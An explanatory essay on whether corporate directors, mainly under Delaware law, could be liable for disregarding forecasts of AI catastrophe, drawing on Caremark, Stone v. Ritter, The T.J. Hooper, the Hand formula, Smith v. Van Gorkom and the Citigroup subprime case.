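# Should boards face liability for disregarding forecasts of AI risk?

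## What directors owe their company and when courts hold them liable

Directors' liability law determines when directors must pay out of their own money for harm to their company. In a hypothetical case involving a forecast, the safety staff of a company that trains AI models give the board a paper in which they estimate a 5 percent chance that the next model will cause a catastrophe. The directors question the staff for an hour and vote to go ahead. A year later the catastrophe happens. Claims and fines wipe out most of the company's value, and a shareholder sues to make the directors repay the loss.

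The staff's 5 percent is a forecast, meaning an estimate from experts, a model or a market of how likely a future event is. Whether the directors could lose this suit under present law is a separate question from whether they should. Both answers start from rules that judges developed in cases about quite different problems, such as illegal payments to doctors. Most of those rules come from Delaware. The State of Delaware's *Facts and Myths* reports that 67.7% of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, and the law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties, wherever the company has its offices.

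### The board and its two duties

A board of directors is a small group, normally elected by shareholders, that holds final authority over a company. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, directors either manage the business or direct those who do. In a large company, they direct others. They hire the chief executive, approve mergers and other major steps, and leave the rest to officers and employees.

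Directors owe the company two duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide with reasonable care. A director who approves a merger without asking about the price has probably breached it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company rather than for themselves. A director who buys the company's land cheaply through a relative's firm has a loyalty problem, even if he read the contract carefully.

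Directors owe both duties to the company and its shareholders. People injured by the catastrophe cannot sue for breach of these duties, though they may well have claims against the company under other law. In a shareholder's suit, their injuries matter only to the extent that they cost the company money.

### Why courts leave business decisions alone

A shareholder who challenges the vote to go ahead must overcome the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors decided on an informed basis and in good faith. While the presumption stands, a court will not ask whether the decision was good. William Allen, who then headed the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company disputes, explained the rule in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996). A judge may think a decision "stupid" or "egregious", he wrote, and still have no ground for liability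 if the directors reached it by a rational process or in a good-faith effort to serve the company.

One reason courts defer to directors is the risk of hindsight bias. If directors accept a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe and it happens, the judge already knows the outcome when reviewing their decision. That outcome alone is weak evidence that the gamble was reckless, since one in twenty such risks comes true. Allen expected second-guessing by "ill-equipped judges or juries" to do investors more harm than good.

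Another reason is that liability can discourage worthwhile risks. Take a project with a 90 percent chance of earning $200 million and a 10 percent chance of losing $500 million. On average it earns $130 million, and an investor with money in fifty companies wants every one of them to accept such projects. A director who might personally have to repay part of the loss, and who would keep almost none of the gain, has good reason to vote no. Allen made this argument in a footnote, without the numbers. He added that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors, and he quoted Learned Hand, the federal judge who in 1924 had excused a passive director by asking, "Must a director guarantee that his judgment is good?"

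The argument from risk is sound for the losses Allen had in mind, because an investor in fifty companies can absorb the failure of one. A catastrophe that also damages the other forty-nine, or harms people who own no shares, is a different kind of loss, which the Caremark case did not require him to consider.

The business judgment rule protects only decisions. In *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984), quoted in the online casebook H2O's version of *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court explained that the rule has no role where directors "absent a conscious decision, failed to act". A conscious decision to do nothing can still be a valid business judgment. So the law needed a separate standard for boards that never considered a problem.

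### The oversight duty

The company in the Caremark case sold home infusions, growth hormone and other treatments, and it had consulting and research contracts with some of the doctors who prescribed them. Federal law forbids paying for referrals of Medicare and Medicaid patients. In 1994 prosecutors charged the company with multiple felonies, and it eventually paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors to recover the money, although the directors had never voted to pay for referrals.

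The precedent in *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963) weighed against the shareholders. In that case, which arose after a company broke the antitrust laws, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run "a corporate system of espionage". Read broadly, that would make ignorance a complete defence. Allen read it narrowly, as allowing directors to trust employees until there is reason not to. He noted that the Supreme Court had since come to take the board's role far more seriously, especially in takeover cases, and that a board cannot supervise without timely information. He also noted that since 1991 federal sentencing guidelines had rewarded companies that had programmes for detecting violations of law.

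Allen concluded that directors must try in good faith to see that the company has a reporting system they judge adequate to bring them the right information in time. Lawyers often call this oversight duty the Caremark duty. How detailed the system should be is a business judgment. Only "a sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith. Allen called this test "quite high" and defended it by arguing that capable people would otherwise refuse to serve.

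Caremark's directors easily passed this test. They had an ethics committee, an outside auditor's report that found no material weakness in the company's controls, a manual that forbade payments for referrals and a telephone line for reporting misconduct. Most relevant to forecasts, Allen wrote that the board's failure to predict accurately how badly things would turn out did not support an inference of a breach.

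Ten years later the Delaware Supreme Court adopted his test in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006), a suit against fifteen present and former directors of AmSouth, a bank holding company that had settled with federal prosecutors. Directors can breach the oversight duty in two ways, as the law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained in *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Extremely Heavy Burden to Hold Directors Liable*. They may have "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or set one up and then "consciously failed" to monitor it. Lawyers call a complaint that no system existed an information-systems claim, and a complaint that directors ignored what the system reported a red-flags claim. A red flag is a warning that reached the board and pointed to a specific wrong or danger.

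Both claims require bad faith, which means knowingly disregarding a duty. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) held that good faith is part of the duty of loyalty, not a separate duty, according to a summary by Richards, Layton & Finger, the law firm that had acted for the directors. A director who knows he should be monitoring the company and does not is therefore disloyal even if he gains nothing by it, while one who honestly thinks a poor reporting system is adequate is only mistaken. Allen had treated oversight as a matter of care, and the directors he thought could be liable included those who "should have known" of lawbreaking and made no good-faith effort to stop it. Since *Stone*, it is not enough that a director should have known, because, as H2O summarises the law, inaction breaches a duty only when it amounts to disloyalty.

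In 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that corporate officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight.

### Who would actually pay

Even if courts were more willing to punish carelessness, most plaintiffs would get nothing by proving it. Delaware's legislature changed the law in 1986, a year after the Trans Union judgment against directors who had sold their company without informing themselves. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation* lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breach of the duty of care. Large companies commonly have such a provision, called an exculpation clause.

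An exculpation clause cannot cover disloyalty, acts not in good faith, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that gave the director an improper personal benefit. It affects only damages, so a court may still order a board to act or to stop acting. It also cannot protect officers from suits brought on the company's behalf, which leaves a chief executive more exposed than the outside directors at the same meeting. If the directors in the imagined case had skimmed the safety paper and voted without discussion, that might be gross negligence, the degree of carelessness that Delaware courts require for a breach of the duty of care. With an exculpation clause in the charter, the outside directors would owe no damages for it.

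Indemnity is the company's promise to cover its directors' costs. When outsiders sue, the company may pay the director's legal fees, any settlement and any judgment, provided the director acted in good faith. When the claim belongs to the company itself, the company may pay only expenses such as legal fees, because otherwise it would be giving the director the money to pay the company. A director found liable to the company loses even those expenses unless the court decides that fairness requires them. During the case, the company may advance legal costs as they fall due if the director promises to repay them.

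A Delaware company may buy directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance to cover its directors against any liability, including those it could not lawfully indemnify. Irvin, Tucker and colleagues note in *AI Comes to the Board Room in a Black Box* that these policies typically exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only once a court has finally decided that the director committed them. Under such a policy, a director who settles before judgment keeps the cover. This encourages both sides to settle and is one reason directors so rarely pay anything themselves.

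Because of these arrangements, a claim of carelessness against a Delaware board yields no money, so the plaintiff in nearly every serious case has to allege disloyalty, usually in the form of bad faith.

### How a suit proceeds

The shareholder in the imagined case would bring a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors. Any money the directors pay goes to the company.

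A complaint of this kind must state particular facts, but the plaintiff cannot see the other side's files until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. So before suing, the shareholder uses section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute, which gives shareholders a right to inspect company records for a proper purpose. Investigating possible wrongdoing qualifies if the shareholder can show a credible basis for suspecting it. Perkins Coie (2025) recounts that Delaware courts used to allow inspection of emails where formal board records fell short. Justia's *NVIDIA Corporation v. City of Westland Police & Fire Retirement System* summarises a case in which the Court of Chancery ordered the chip company NVIDIA to hand over specific sets of emails and certain communications with its chief executive.

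In March 2025 Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records. The amended section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, has a closed list of nine kinds of record. The relevant ones are board and committee minutes, and materials the board received in connection with actions it took. Emails are not on the list. If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce the nearest equivalent. For anything further, the shareholder must show a "compelling need" and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that the specific records are necessary and essential. The demand must also describe its purpose and the records with reasonable particularity. *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) adds that companies with thorough board records stand to gain most from the change.

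Courts have said little about the new text. According to *Chancery Interprets New Section 220* (2026), a magistrate in a share-valuation case in December 2025 took the meaning of "compelling need" from the strict rules on when one side in a lawsuit may see the other side's lawyers' working papers. Two weeks later, in *Moran v. Unation, Inc*, Wright (2025) called the amendments the most sweeping changes to the section "in at least a generation", then granted a shareholder nearly everything he had asked for. But Wright took the shareholder's facts as true because the company had failed to defend the case, so the ruling is a poor guide to how a contested demand would fare.

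In February 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the parts of the same act that cover transactions in which directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest (Debevoise, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor*, 2026). The challengers had not contested the records provisions.

The Delaware Supreme Court also ruled in two suits under the old text. In March 2026 a divided court let a Paramount shareholder support his suspicions with reliable hearsay and, in exceptional circumstances, with evidence that emerged after his demand (A&O Shearman, *Del. Supreme Court Expands Section 220 Evidence Rules*, 2026). That should help a shareholder whose first evidence is a news report about an internal forecast, since the credible-basis test has survived the amendments. In the other suit, the court refused a shareholder of the advertising company The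 Trade Desk access to directors' emails, which shareholders did not usually get even before the amendments (Law360, *Del. Justices Back Trade Desk In Nevada Records Fight*).

Under the new list, access to a forecast depends, oddly, on who received it and whether the board acted. A safety paper in the directors' meeting pack ahead of a vote is open to inspection, but the same paper attached to an email between two executives is not, unless there is a compelling need. If the board saw the paper at a meeting where it took no action, its status is less clear, because the minutes are on the list but a company could argue that the paper itself is not.

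Once shareholders have the records, they face the demand rule. The claim belongs to the company, and the board ordinarily decides whether the company sues, so shareholders must ask the board to act or show that asking would be futile. Asking is usually futile if at least half the directors cannot judge the matter fairly because they face a substantial likelihood of personal liability, took a material benefit from the wrong, or depend on someone who faces such liability or took such a benefit. A claim that directors failed in oversight is generally dismissed at this stage unless they face a substantial likelihood of liability. The AmSouth shareholders lost because they had made no demand and had not shown that it would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court relied largely on a report by the accountants KPMG in affirming the dismissal.

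The directors also move to dismiss by arguing that the complaint, even if true, describes no breach for which they could owe money. Caremark's directors prepared both defences, citing the lack of particular facts and the exculpation clause in the charter. Most of the contest takes place over the motion to dismiss, because a plaintiff who defeats it gains access to internal files and the prospect of a trial, which gives defendants strong reasons to settle.

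A settlement needs the court's approval. The Caremark plaintiffs first asked that directors who were also officers give up stock options, then dropped the request. The company agreed to a new compliance committee of four directors, at least four committee meetings a year and some tighter procedures. Allen called the benefits "very modest" but approved the settlement because the claims were so weak. The plaintiffs' lawyers received $869,000 in fees and expenses, and the directors paid nothing.

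### Three complaints about a forecast

Courts treat a shareholder's suit over a forecast very differently depending on whether the shareholder claims that the board never sought the forecast, never received it, or received it and disregarded it.

If the directors never asked how likely a catastrophe was, the natural claim is that they had no reporting system for the danger. This claim is hard to win because plaintiffs must show that the directors "utterly" failed to implement one. Delaware does not require boards to commission forecasts, and Chancellor Allen's Caremark opinion left the level of detail to the directors, so a regular risk report without a single probability might be enough to defeat the claim. Directors would face a greater risk of liability if they knew a forecast was available and avoided it so they could deny knowledge. That looks like conscious disregard, though it is difficult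 to prove from minutes.

When staff write a forecast and an executive keeps it from the board, the directors are usually not liable. If they had a working system and did not know the specifics, Allen wrote, "they cannot be faulted". Plaintiffs have a stronger case against the executive, who owes his own duty of oversight and whom an exculpation clause cannot protect in a derivative suit. But most of the evidence will be in emails below board level, which the 2025 amendments made harder to obtain.

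If directors ignored a forecast that reached the board, with no discussion and no decision, the business judgment rule does not protect them and a shareholder can bring a red-flags claim. The shareholder must still show that the directors knew they had a duty to respond and that the forecast was specific enough to call for a response. Courts have been much readier to find this when the warning concerned lawbreaking than when it concerned business risk. Citigroup shareholders, for example, lost their claim that directors had ignored market warnings before the 2008 crisis.

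If instead the directors discussed the forecast and decided to proceed, the rule protects them again. The directors who heard the 5 percent figure, questioned the staff for an hour and voted to go ahead are therefore in a stronger position than a board that left the paper unread. Their position improves further if another expert told them the risk was lower. The statute fully protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe to be within that expert's competence. A board with two conflicting forecasts can therefore rely on the milder one, as long as the directors believe that forecast.

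The protection ends if going ahead breaks the law. Directors who knowingly cause the company to violate the statutes and regulations that bind it act disloyally, however carefully they deliberate and however profitable the violation looks. So if a statute forbade releasing a model above some level of risk, and the staff's 5 percent estimate was above it, the hour of questions would become evidence against the directors, because it would show that they knew.

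## The T.J. Hooper: liability for not listening to weather forecasts

The directors in the imagined case at least had the forecast. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 shipping case, a tugboat company lost because it had not equipped itself to hear one. The claimants, businesses that had lost coal and barges, had to prove only that the company had failed to take reasonable care, whereas a shareholder suing directors for failed oversight must prove bad faith.

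In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were heading from Virginia to New York, each towing three coal barges. They passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter, in fair weather at about midnight on 8 March. By noon the next day they were in a gale. The last barge in each tow leaked, its pumps failed, and it sank on 10 March, after rescuers had taken off the crew. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a Second Circuit opinion by Learned Hand, who had excused a passive director eight years earlier, gives the fullest account of these events.

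The government's weather bureau at Arlington broadcast a forecast by radio at ten every morning and ten every evening. On the morning of the 8th it predicted moderate winds, increasing on Friday the 9th, and fair weather that night. The evening forecast predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong". Neither tug received either broadcast because the masters' own radios, which Hand described as "partly a toy", were not working. The company had neither supplied nor checked the radios.

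### What the other masters did

The missing radios mattered only if working ones would have changed the outcome. The company could argue that they would not have, because the sky was clear, the forecast was mild, and a master who heard it might well have carried on.

The claimants had unusually good evidence against this. The master of another tow heading north that day picked up the substance of the morning forecast around noon. His barometer was also falling slightly, and he put in at the breakwater that afternoon. Three more tows followed him. Two of their masters testified, and both had received the Arlington forecast or something like it. Hand thought the first master perhaps too cautious, and accepted that the others had partly followed his example and might not have stopped for the forecast alone. But the masters were experts with no stake in the lawsuit, and they had decided to stop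 without knowing that a gale was coming.

The Hooper and the Montrose would also have had the evening forecast, which predicted worse weather, about two hours before they passed the breakwater. The master of the Montrose testified that he would certainly have put in if he had heard it. The master of the Hooper said he would have turned back too, but Hand discounted this answer because the lawyer's question had described the forecast as a "storm warning".

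The forecast was not very good, as Hand admitted. It gave no probability, and "fresh to strong" was a poor description of a wind that blew at forty to fifty miles an hour for five hours or more. But causation required only that a prudent master who heard the forecast would have judged the risk not worth taking. The company was liable even though sound barges would probably have survived the gale, because, Hand wrote, a master should not put his tow to every test that it could survive.

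Hand was more forgiving about what the masters did after the storm broke. Turning the tows to face the sea might have been worse than keeping on, and he treated the masters' choice as final unless they had made a plain error. This deference to a hard decision by the people on the spot resembles the business judgment rule. He did not extend it to the company's earlier failure to give them the information they needed.

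### Custom as a defence

The trial judge in New York had reached the same result in 1931 on less controversial grounds. According to Quimbee's summary of his ruling, *The T.J. Hooper*, a witness testified that 90 percent of coastal tugs carried radios, and the judge found the practice almost universal. Casebriefsco's *The T.J. Hooper* adds that he thought the standard for a seaworthy vessel changes as new devices come into common use, so the owner had a duty to supply working sets. On this reasoning, the company lost because it had not followed the common practice of its own industry.

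Hand disagreed about the facts. He wrote that only one line equipped its tugs with radios and the other owners left the matter to their crews. The two findings are compatible if the 90 percent included sets that masters had bought for themselves. But Hand's version let the company argue that it had done what most owners did. He rejected that defence. Common practice is usually a good guide to reasonable care, he wrote, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device. Courts decide what care requires, and some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

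Hand did not need to go that far because, as he noted, there was no settled custom about radios, since only some tugs had them. The court could simply say that the owners who thought radios necessary were right and the others were too slack. The Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit decision, and not all later courts have read it broadly. In *SEC v. Crofters* (1972), a federal court in Ohio cited it for the narrower rule that judges override an industry's custom only when later technology has made the custom negligent.

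Some scholars think courts should give custom more weight. Richard Epstein, who traced the history of the question in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), wrote in *Some Reflections on Custom in the IP Universe* that he still defended custom in a wide range of accident and contract disputes. The usual argument is that people in a trade know the costs of a precaution better than a judge who sees one accident, and that customers can bargain for more safety if they are willing to pay for it. This argument has some force against Hand's decision, because the barge owner had a towing contract with the tug company and could have insisted on a radio. It is much weaker when the likely victims are strangers. Someone who loses a home or a relative in an AI catastrophe may never have dealt with the developer, and so would have had no chance to bargain for more safety.

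Custom hurts defendants more reliably than it helps them. According to Lawfare, courts generally treat failure to meet an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. After *Hooper*, meeting them is only weak evidence of care. An AI developer could not safely answer a negligence claim by showing that its rivals also ignored forecasts of catastrophe, and a plaintiff could use a more careful rival against it. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that Anthropic gave one powerful model only to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely. If a rival were sued over a comparable model it had released to everyone at once, the plaintiff could cite Anthropic's staged release, much as the *Hooper* court cited the one line that supplied radios.

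### Who paid

Both courts held each tug jointly liable with its barge to the owners of the lost coal, because the barges had been unfit for the voyage too. Each tug also owed half the damages for the loss of its barge. Shipping law allows claims against the vessel itself, but the tugs' owner, the Eastern Transportation Company, had to pay. Formally, the company's fault was unseaworthiness, meaning it had sent out badly equipped vessels. Hand decided what equipment they needed by asking what reasonable prudence required, which is the test for negligence.

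No director was a party to the case. The claimants were outsiders who had lost property at sea, and the company owed them reasonable care regardless of what its board had discussed. The business judgment rule does not protect a company from claims by the people it injures.

If Eastern's shareholders had then sued its directors under today's Delaware law to recover what the company had paid, they would almost certainly have lost, because leaving radios to the crews looks careless rather than disloyal. To win, they would have needed something like a memo from a tug's master asking for working radios, which the directors knew they had to deal with and deliberately ignored.

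The same document can therefore hurt the company and help its directors. If the safety staff's paper is on file when the catastrophe happens, the injured will use it to show that the company foresaw the danger. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that an AI developer in this position is worse placed than the tug company, which had only failed to acquire the means of receiving a warning. They are discussing warnings that AI systems generate in their own logs, but the argument applies at least as well to a written forecast from staff. Their argument is sound as applied to the company, but when a shareholder sues the directors, minutes recording an hour of questions about the same paper are the directors' best evidence.

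### The Hand formula

In 1932 Hand left open how cheap a precaution must be, or how likely the harm, before a company has to act. He gave an answer in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), which also concerned a barge. In January 1944 the Anna C was moored at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. A tug's workers adjusted her lines badly, and she drifted off with five other barges. A tanker's propeller holed her, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to save her, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because her attendant had gone ashore the previous evening. The court had to decide whether her owner should bear part of the loss because the attendant was absent.

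Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three variables: the probability that the barge breaks away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when

B < P × L

Hand put no figures into the formula. He observed that the danger grows when a storm threatens or the harbour is crowded, and concluded that the attendant should have been aboard during daylight working hours. The owner recovered only two-thirds of its loss from the sinking. Hand left open whether an attendant must stay aboard at night, and said that custom might control that question.

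A forecast affects the formula through P. In one of the earlier decisions Hand listed, his court had agreed that it was negligent to leave a moored barge unattended despite storm warnings. Such a warning raises P, so a precaution that was optional can become a duty within the same day.

This example applies the formula to a delayed AI release, using invented figures. A developer's safety staff say that releasing a finished model now carries a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost other people $200 billion, and that three more months of testing would remove the danger. The delay would cost the company $3 billion. The expected harm is 5 percent of $200 billion, or $10 billion, which is more than the cost of the delay, so releasing now is negligent. The table shows what happens if the staff's estimate is ten times higher or lower.

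| Forecast chance of disaster (P) | Expected harm (P × L) | Cost of delay (B) | Must the company delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | $100 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| 5 percent | $10 billion | $3 billion | Yes |
| 0.5 percent | $1 billion | $3 billion | No |

The answer changes at 1.5 percent. Two honest experts could easily give estimates on opposite sides of that figure, and after a disaster each party to the lawsuit would call the one whose estimate helped its case.

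The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If testing would only halve the risk, the threshold doubles to 3 percent, because the same delay prevents half as much expected harm. The cost of delay may also be larger than the company's own loss. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers partly because it takes account of the benefits of a risky activity to other people. If a three-month delay also deprived users of $9 billion in benefits, B would rise to $12 billion and the staff's forecast of 5 percent would fall below the threshold. If instead L were $20 trillion and the delay still cost $3 billion, the threshold would fall to 0.015 percent, and forecasts of 5 percent and 0.5 percent would both be well above it.

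The formula also counts losses that shareholders don't bear. If the company in the example is worth $40 billion, its shareholders can lose no more than that in the disaster. At a 5 percent probability, their expected loss is at most $2 billion, less than the $3 billion the delay would cost them. Releasing now is then negligent towards the public but profitable, on average, for the shareholders to whom the directors answer.

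### From tugs to AI developers

The forecast in *Hooper* was easy to get, and Hand noted that a suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable if the owner kept it in repair. Heeding the forecast was also easy, because it meant waiting in shelter while the weather passed. An AI developer can likewise ask its own staff or outside forecasters for an estimate at trivial cost compared with training a model. Some responses, such as another round of tests or a release to a few trusted users first, are also small burdens compared with the harm at stake. A long delay in a race with rivals is not a small burden, so *Hooper* helps a plaintiff less there.

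The weather bureau also made its forecasts whether or not anyone on the Hooper was listening, so the claimants could prove exactly what the tugs had missed. But a company's internal forecast exists only if the company commissions it. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability may discourage developers from investigating their own risks. If a developer never investigates, a plaintiff would have to rely on forecasts that outsiders had published, or show that a careful developer would have investigated.

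The analogy to AI forecasts is weakest on track record. The bureau issued more than 700 forecasts a year, and any master could compare each one with the next day's weather. The masters also knew March gales and what one could do to a line of loaded barges. Hand never discussed how accurate the forecasts had been. He described them as "based upon the widest possible information" and relied on four masters who had trusted them enough to stop. Nobody can check a forecast of an AI catastrophe in that way, and people dispute how much trust such forecasts deserve. Before a court could take P from the forecast, as Hand in effect did, it would have to decide whether a prudent developer would have believed the number.

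## Trans Union and Citigroup: an uninformed sale and unheeded market warnings

Delaware courts have only once made directors with no conflict of interest pay damages for carelessness, according to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a teaching edition of the 1985 case. Trans Union's directors had agreed to sell the company without finding out what it was worth.

### How the board sold Trans Union

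Trans Union leased railcars. It had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use its tax credits. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chairman and chief executive, was nearing the mandatory retirement age of 65. In September 1980 he began to think about selling the company, and told his managers he would accept $55 a share for his own 75,000 shares.

Horsey recounted what followed in his majority opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. Van Gorkom asked the company's controller whether a buyer who paid $55 a share, mostly with borrowed money, could repay the loans within five years from Trans Union's cash flow and the sale of some weaker divisions. The controller found that the buyer would still owe $50 million to $80 million of the $690 million price. Van Gorkom was disappointed, but on 13 September he proposed $55 a share to Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew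 socially, at Pritzker's home. Within days Pritzker was ready to buy at that price, and he wanted the board's answer by the evening of Sunday the 21st.

The controller calculated how much a buyer could afford to borrow, but nobody at Trans Union had calculated what the company was worth.

The board met at noon on Saturday the 20th. Nine of the ten directors came, and most did not know why Van Gorkom had called the meeting. Senior managers had heard about the sale an hour earlier, and almost all opposed it. Van Gorkom spoke for twenty minutes. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for anyone to study, and Van Gorkom had not read it. The directors had no written summary of the terms and no valuation of the company. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had proposed the price to Pritzker, or how he had arrived at it. Donald Romans, the chief financial officer, told them that he considered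 $55 fair, though only just. According to the directors, a lawyer told them they might face a lawsuit if they refused.

The directors approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening, before any director had read it, at a party he was giving for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera.

### Why the premium did not excuse the directors

Trans Union's shares had closed at $37.25 on the Friday, so Pritzker was offering 48 percent more than the market price. This premium was the directors' best argument, and it helped persuade the trial judge, who ruled for them. The Supreme Court reversed his decision by three votes to two.

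Horsey objected that a premium over the market price is only as informative as the market price itself. The directors believed that the market had undervalued Trans Union for years, largely because of the unusable tax credits. A share price also measures the value of a small stake, and Pritzker was buying the whole company. If control of Trans Union was worth $65 a share, $55 was a bad price even though it was far above $37.25. The court found that the directors had no way to tell whether $55 was enough, but it did not find that the price was too low.

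Romans's department had tested how much debt a buyer could carry at $50 and $60 a share, and later at $55 and $65, and he told the board that this was not a valuation. No director asked why he put $55 at the bottom of his range, asked to see the study, or asked whether his staff could value the company in the 36 hours before Pritzker's deadline. Horsey presumed that Romans would also have told them, if asked, that senior managers thought the offer inadequate. Horsey did not insist on an investment bank's opinion, because a company's own staff are often better placed to value it. But the statute that protects directors who rely on their officers' reports requires "good faith, not blind, reliance", and he did not think a speech about an unread contract counted as a report.

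The directors also argued that the market had later confirmed the price, because other bidders had months to beat it. But the signed agreement barred Trans Union from seeking other offers. In October the board approved amendments it had not seen, which let the company look for bidders but let it leave the Pritzker deal only for a completed sale or a definitive contract with someone else. The buyout firm Kohlberg Kravis Roberts offered $60 a share in December, subject to financing, and withdrew within hours after one of Trans Union's managers left its group. Van Gorkom had just spoken to that manager, though he denied influencing him. General Electric's credit subsidiary was prepared to pay $2 to $5 a share more than Pritzker but needed extra time, which Pritzker refused. Neither approach became a binding offer, so they don't prove that Trans Union could have sold for more, but they do explain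 why the court gave the market test so little weight.

Nobody asked Romans what his price range measured. It looked like an estimate of what the company was worth, but it was an estimate of what a buyer could finance. A safety team's 5 percent estimate could mislead a board in the same way. It might be the chance that a model crosses some threshold in testing, the chance of a disaster within a year of release, or the chance of a disaster if every safeguard fails. Directors who vote without asking which it is are in much the same position as Trans Union's.

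### The settlement and the legislature's answer

The Trans Union case was a class action, in which shareholders sue for their own losses, so any damages would go to them, not the company. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to determine the fair value of the shares. If it was above $55, the directors would owe the difference.

The parties in the Trans Union case settled for $23.5 million, or about $2 a share, before any court determined the shares' fair value. The directors' insurance paid roughly $10 million. The Pritzkers, who had bought the company and were no longer defendants, paid nearly all of the rest. The directors therefore paid little or nothing themselves, even though they had lost one of the most famous carelessness cases in American company law.

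The judgment alarmed boards, and Open Casebook reports that insurance rates for directors "skyrocketed". In 1986 the legislature responded by allowing exculpation clauses, which let a company's charter spare directors from paying damages for breaching their duty of care. *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2008) called these clauses "now nearly universal". The legislature left the duty unchanged, so a Delaware judge can still find that directors were grossly negligent even if they don't have to pay. Since 2022 charters have also been able to protect senior officers from damages in class actions of this kind. Van Gorkom could now rely on such a clause unless the shareholders proved that he had been disloyal, for example by hiding how he set the price.

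According to Open Casebook, a Delaware court would probably not hold the directors liable on the same facts today, even without an exculpation clause. This prediction about judges' attitudes is hard to test because exculpation clauses have left few cases in which the question matters.

### Citigroup and the subprime warnings

Citigroup's directors could hardly claim they had no warning. The bank was heavily exposed to subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with weak credit. It bought these mortgages, packaged them into securities and sold the securities, sometimes promising to buy them back at the original price. In 2007 it also bought more than $2.7 billion of subprime loans from two struggling lenders.

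In November 2007 Citigroup estimated that its $55 billion of direct subprime exposure had lost $8 billion to $11 billion in value. The next month it took $49 billion of assets onto its balance sheet from seven investment vehicles that could no longer pay their debts. In January 2008 it announced that it had written down a further $18.1 billion and lost $9.83 billion in the quarter.

Citigroup shareholders brought a derivative suit against the directors, arguing that the board had ignored repeated warnings in pursuit of short-term profit. *In re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation* (Chandler, 2009) lists some of the warnings in their 86-page complaint.

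| Date | Public warning |
|---|---|
| May 2005 | The economist Paul Krugman writes in the New York Times that he sees signs of a housing bubble near its final stage |
| May 2006 | Ameriquest, a leading subprime lender, closes all 229 of its retail offices and cuts 3,800 jobs |
| February 2007 | ResMae, another subprime lender, files for bankruptcy and describes the market as crippled |
| April 2007 | Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage company, plans to refinance up to $20 billion of subprime loans that borrowers cannot afford |
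| July 2007 | The rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's downgrade bonds backed by subprime mortgages |
| 1 August 2007 | Two Bear Stearns hedge funds that had invested heavily in subprime mortgages declare bankruptcy |
| 9 August 2007 | The insurer AIG warns that defaults are spreading to borrowers with better credit |
| 18 October 2007 | Standard & Poor's cuts its ratings on $23.35 billion of mortgage securities, including some with the top grade |

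The earliest warning is an economist's opinion, published when Citigroup still had two years to change course. The last is hard evidence, but it came three days after the bank announced a 57 percent fall in quarterly profit. Forecasts tend to arrive in this order, and a plaintiff who lists them together afterwards makes the danger look more obvious than it was in 2005.

### Why the court saw no red flags

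Chancellor Chandler dismissed the oversight claims without a trial. He accepted that the directors may have known the subprime market was deteriorating, and even that it might get worse. He held that this knowledge did not make them liable, because the warnings pointed to possible losses and not to misconduct. In earlier oversight cases employees had broken the law, as when Caremark's staff allegedly paid doctors for referrals. Citigroup's shareholders identified no specific wrongdoing inside the bank that had caused the subprime losses. In Chandler's view, they were complaining about a bad business decision. Such complaints fall under the duty of care, and Citigroup's exculpation clause had removed damages for breaches of that duty.

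He also found nothing to suggest that the directors knew of a failure in the bank's controls. The board's audit and risk committee met eleven times in 2006 and twelve times in 2007, and its duties included discussing the bank's main risks with management. The shareholders argued that the financial experts on that committee should have seen the danger sooner. Chandler replied that expertise does not raise the standard for liability, although what a director actually understands is relevant to whether the director acted in bad faith.

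His deeper reason was hindsight bias, since a judge who knows the outcome cannot reliably tell a bad decision from bad luck. Banks earn money by taking risks, so he thought judges who punished "excessive" risk would be making the central decision of the business themselves.

In a footnote, Chandler added that if directors are liable for failing to predict a crash, shareholders might as well sue them for failing to profit from it by betting against mortgages, and he asked whether there should be "green" flags too. The comparison works for a bank, which can take either side of a trade, but not for every danger. A developer whose model causes a disaster had no opposite trade to make, and a catastrophe can destroy a company, whereas a missed profit leaves it where it was.

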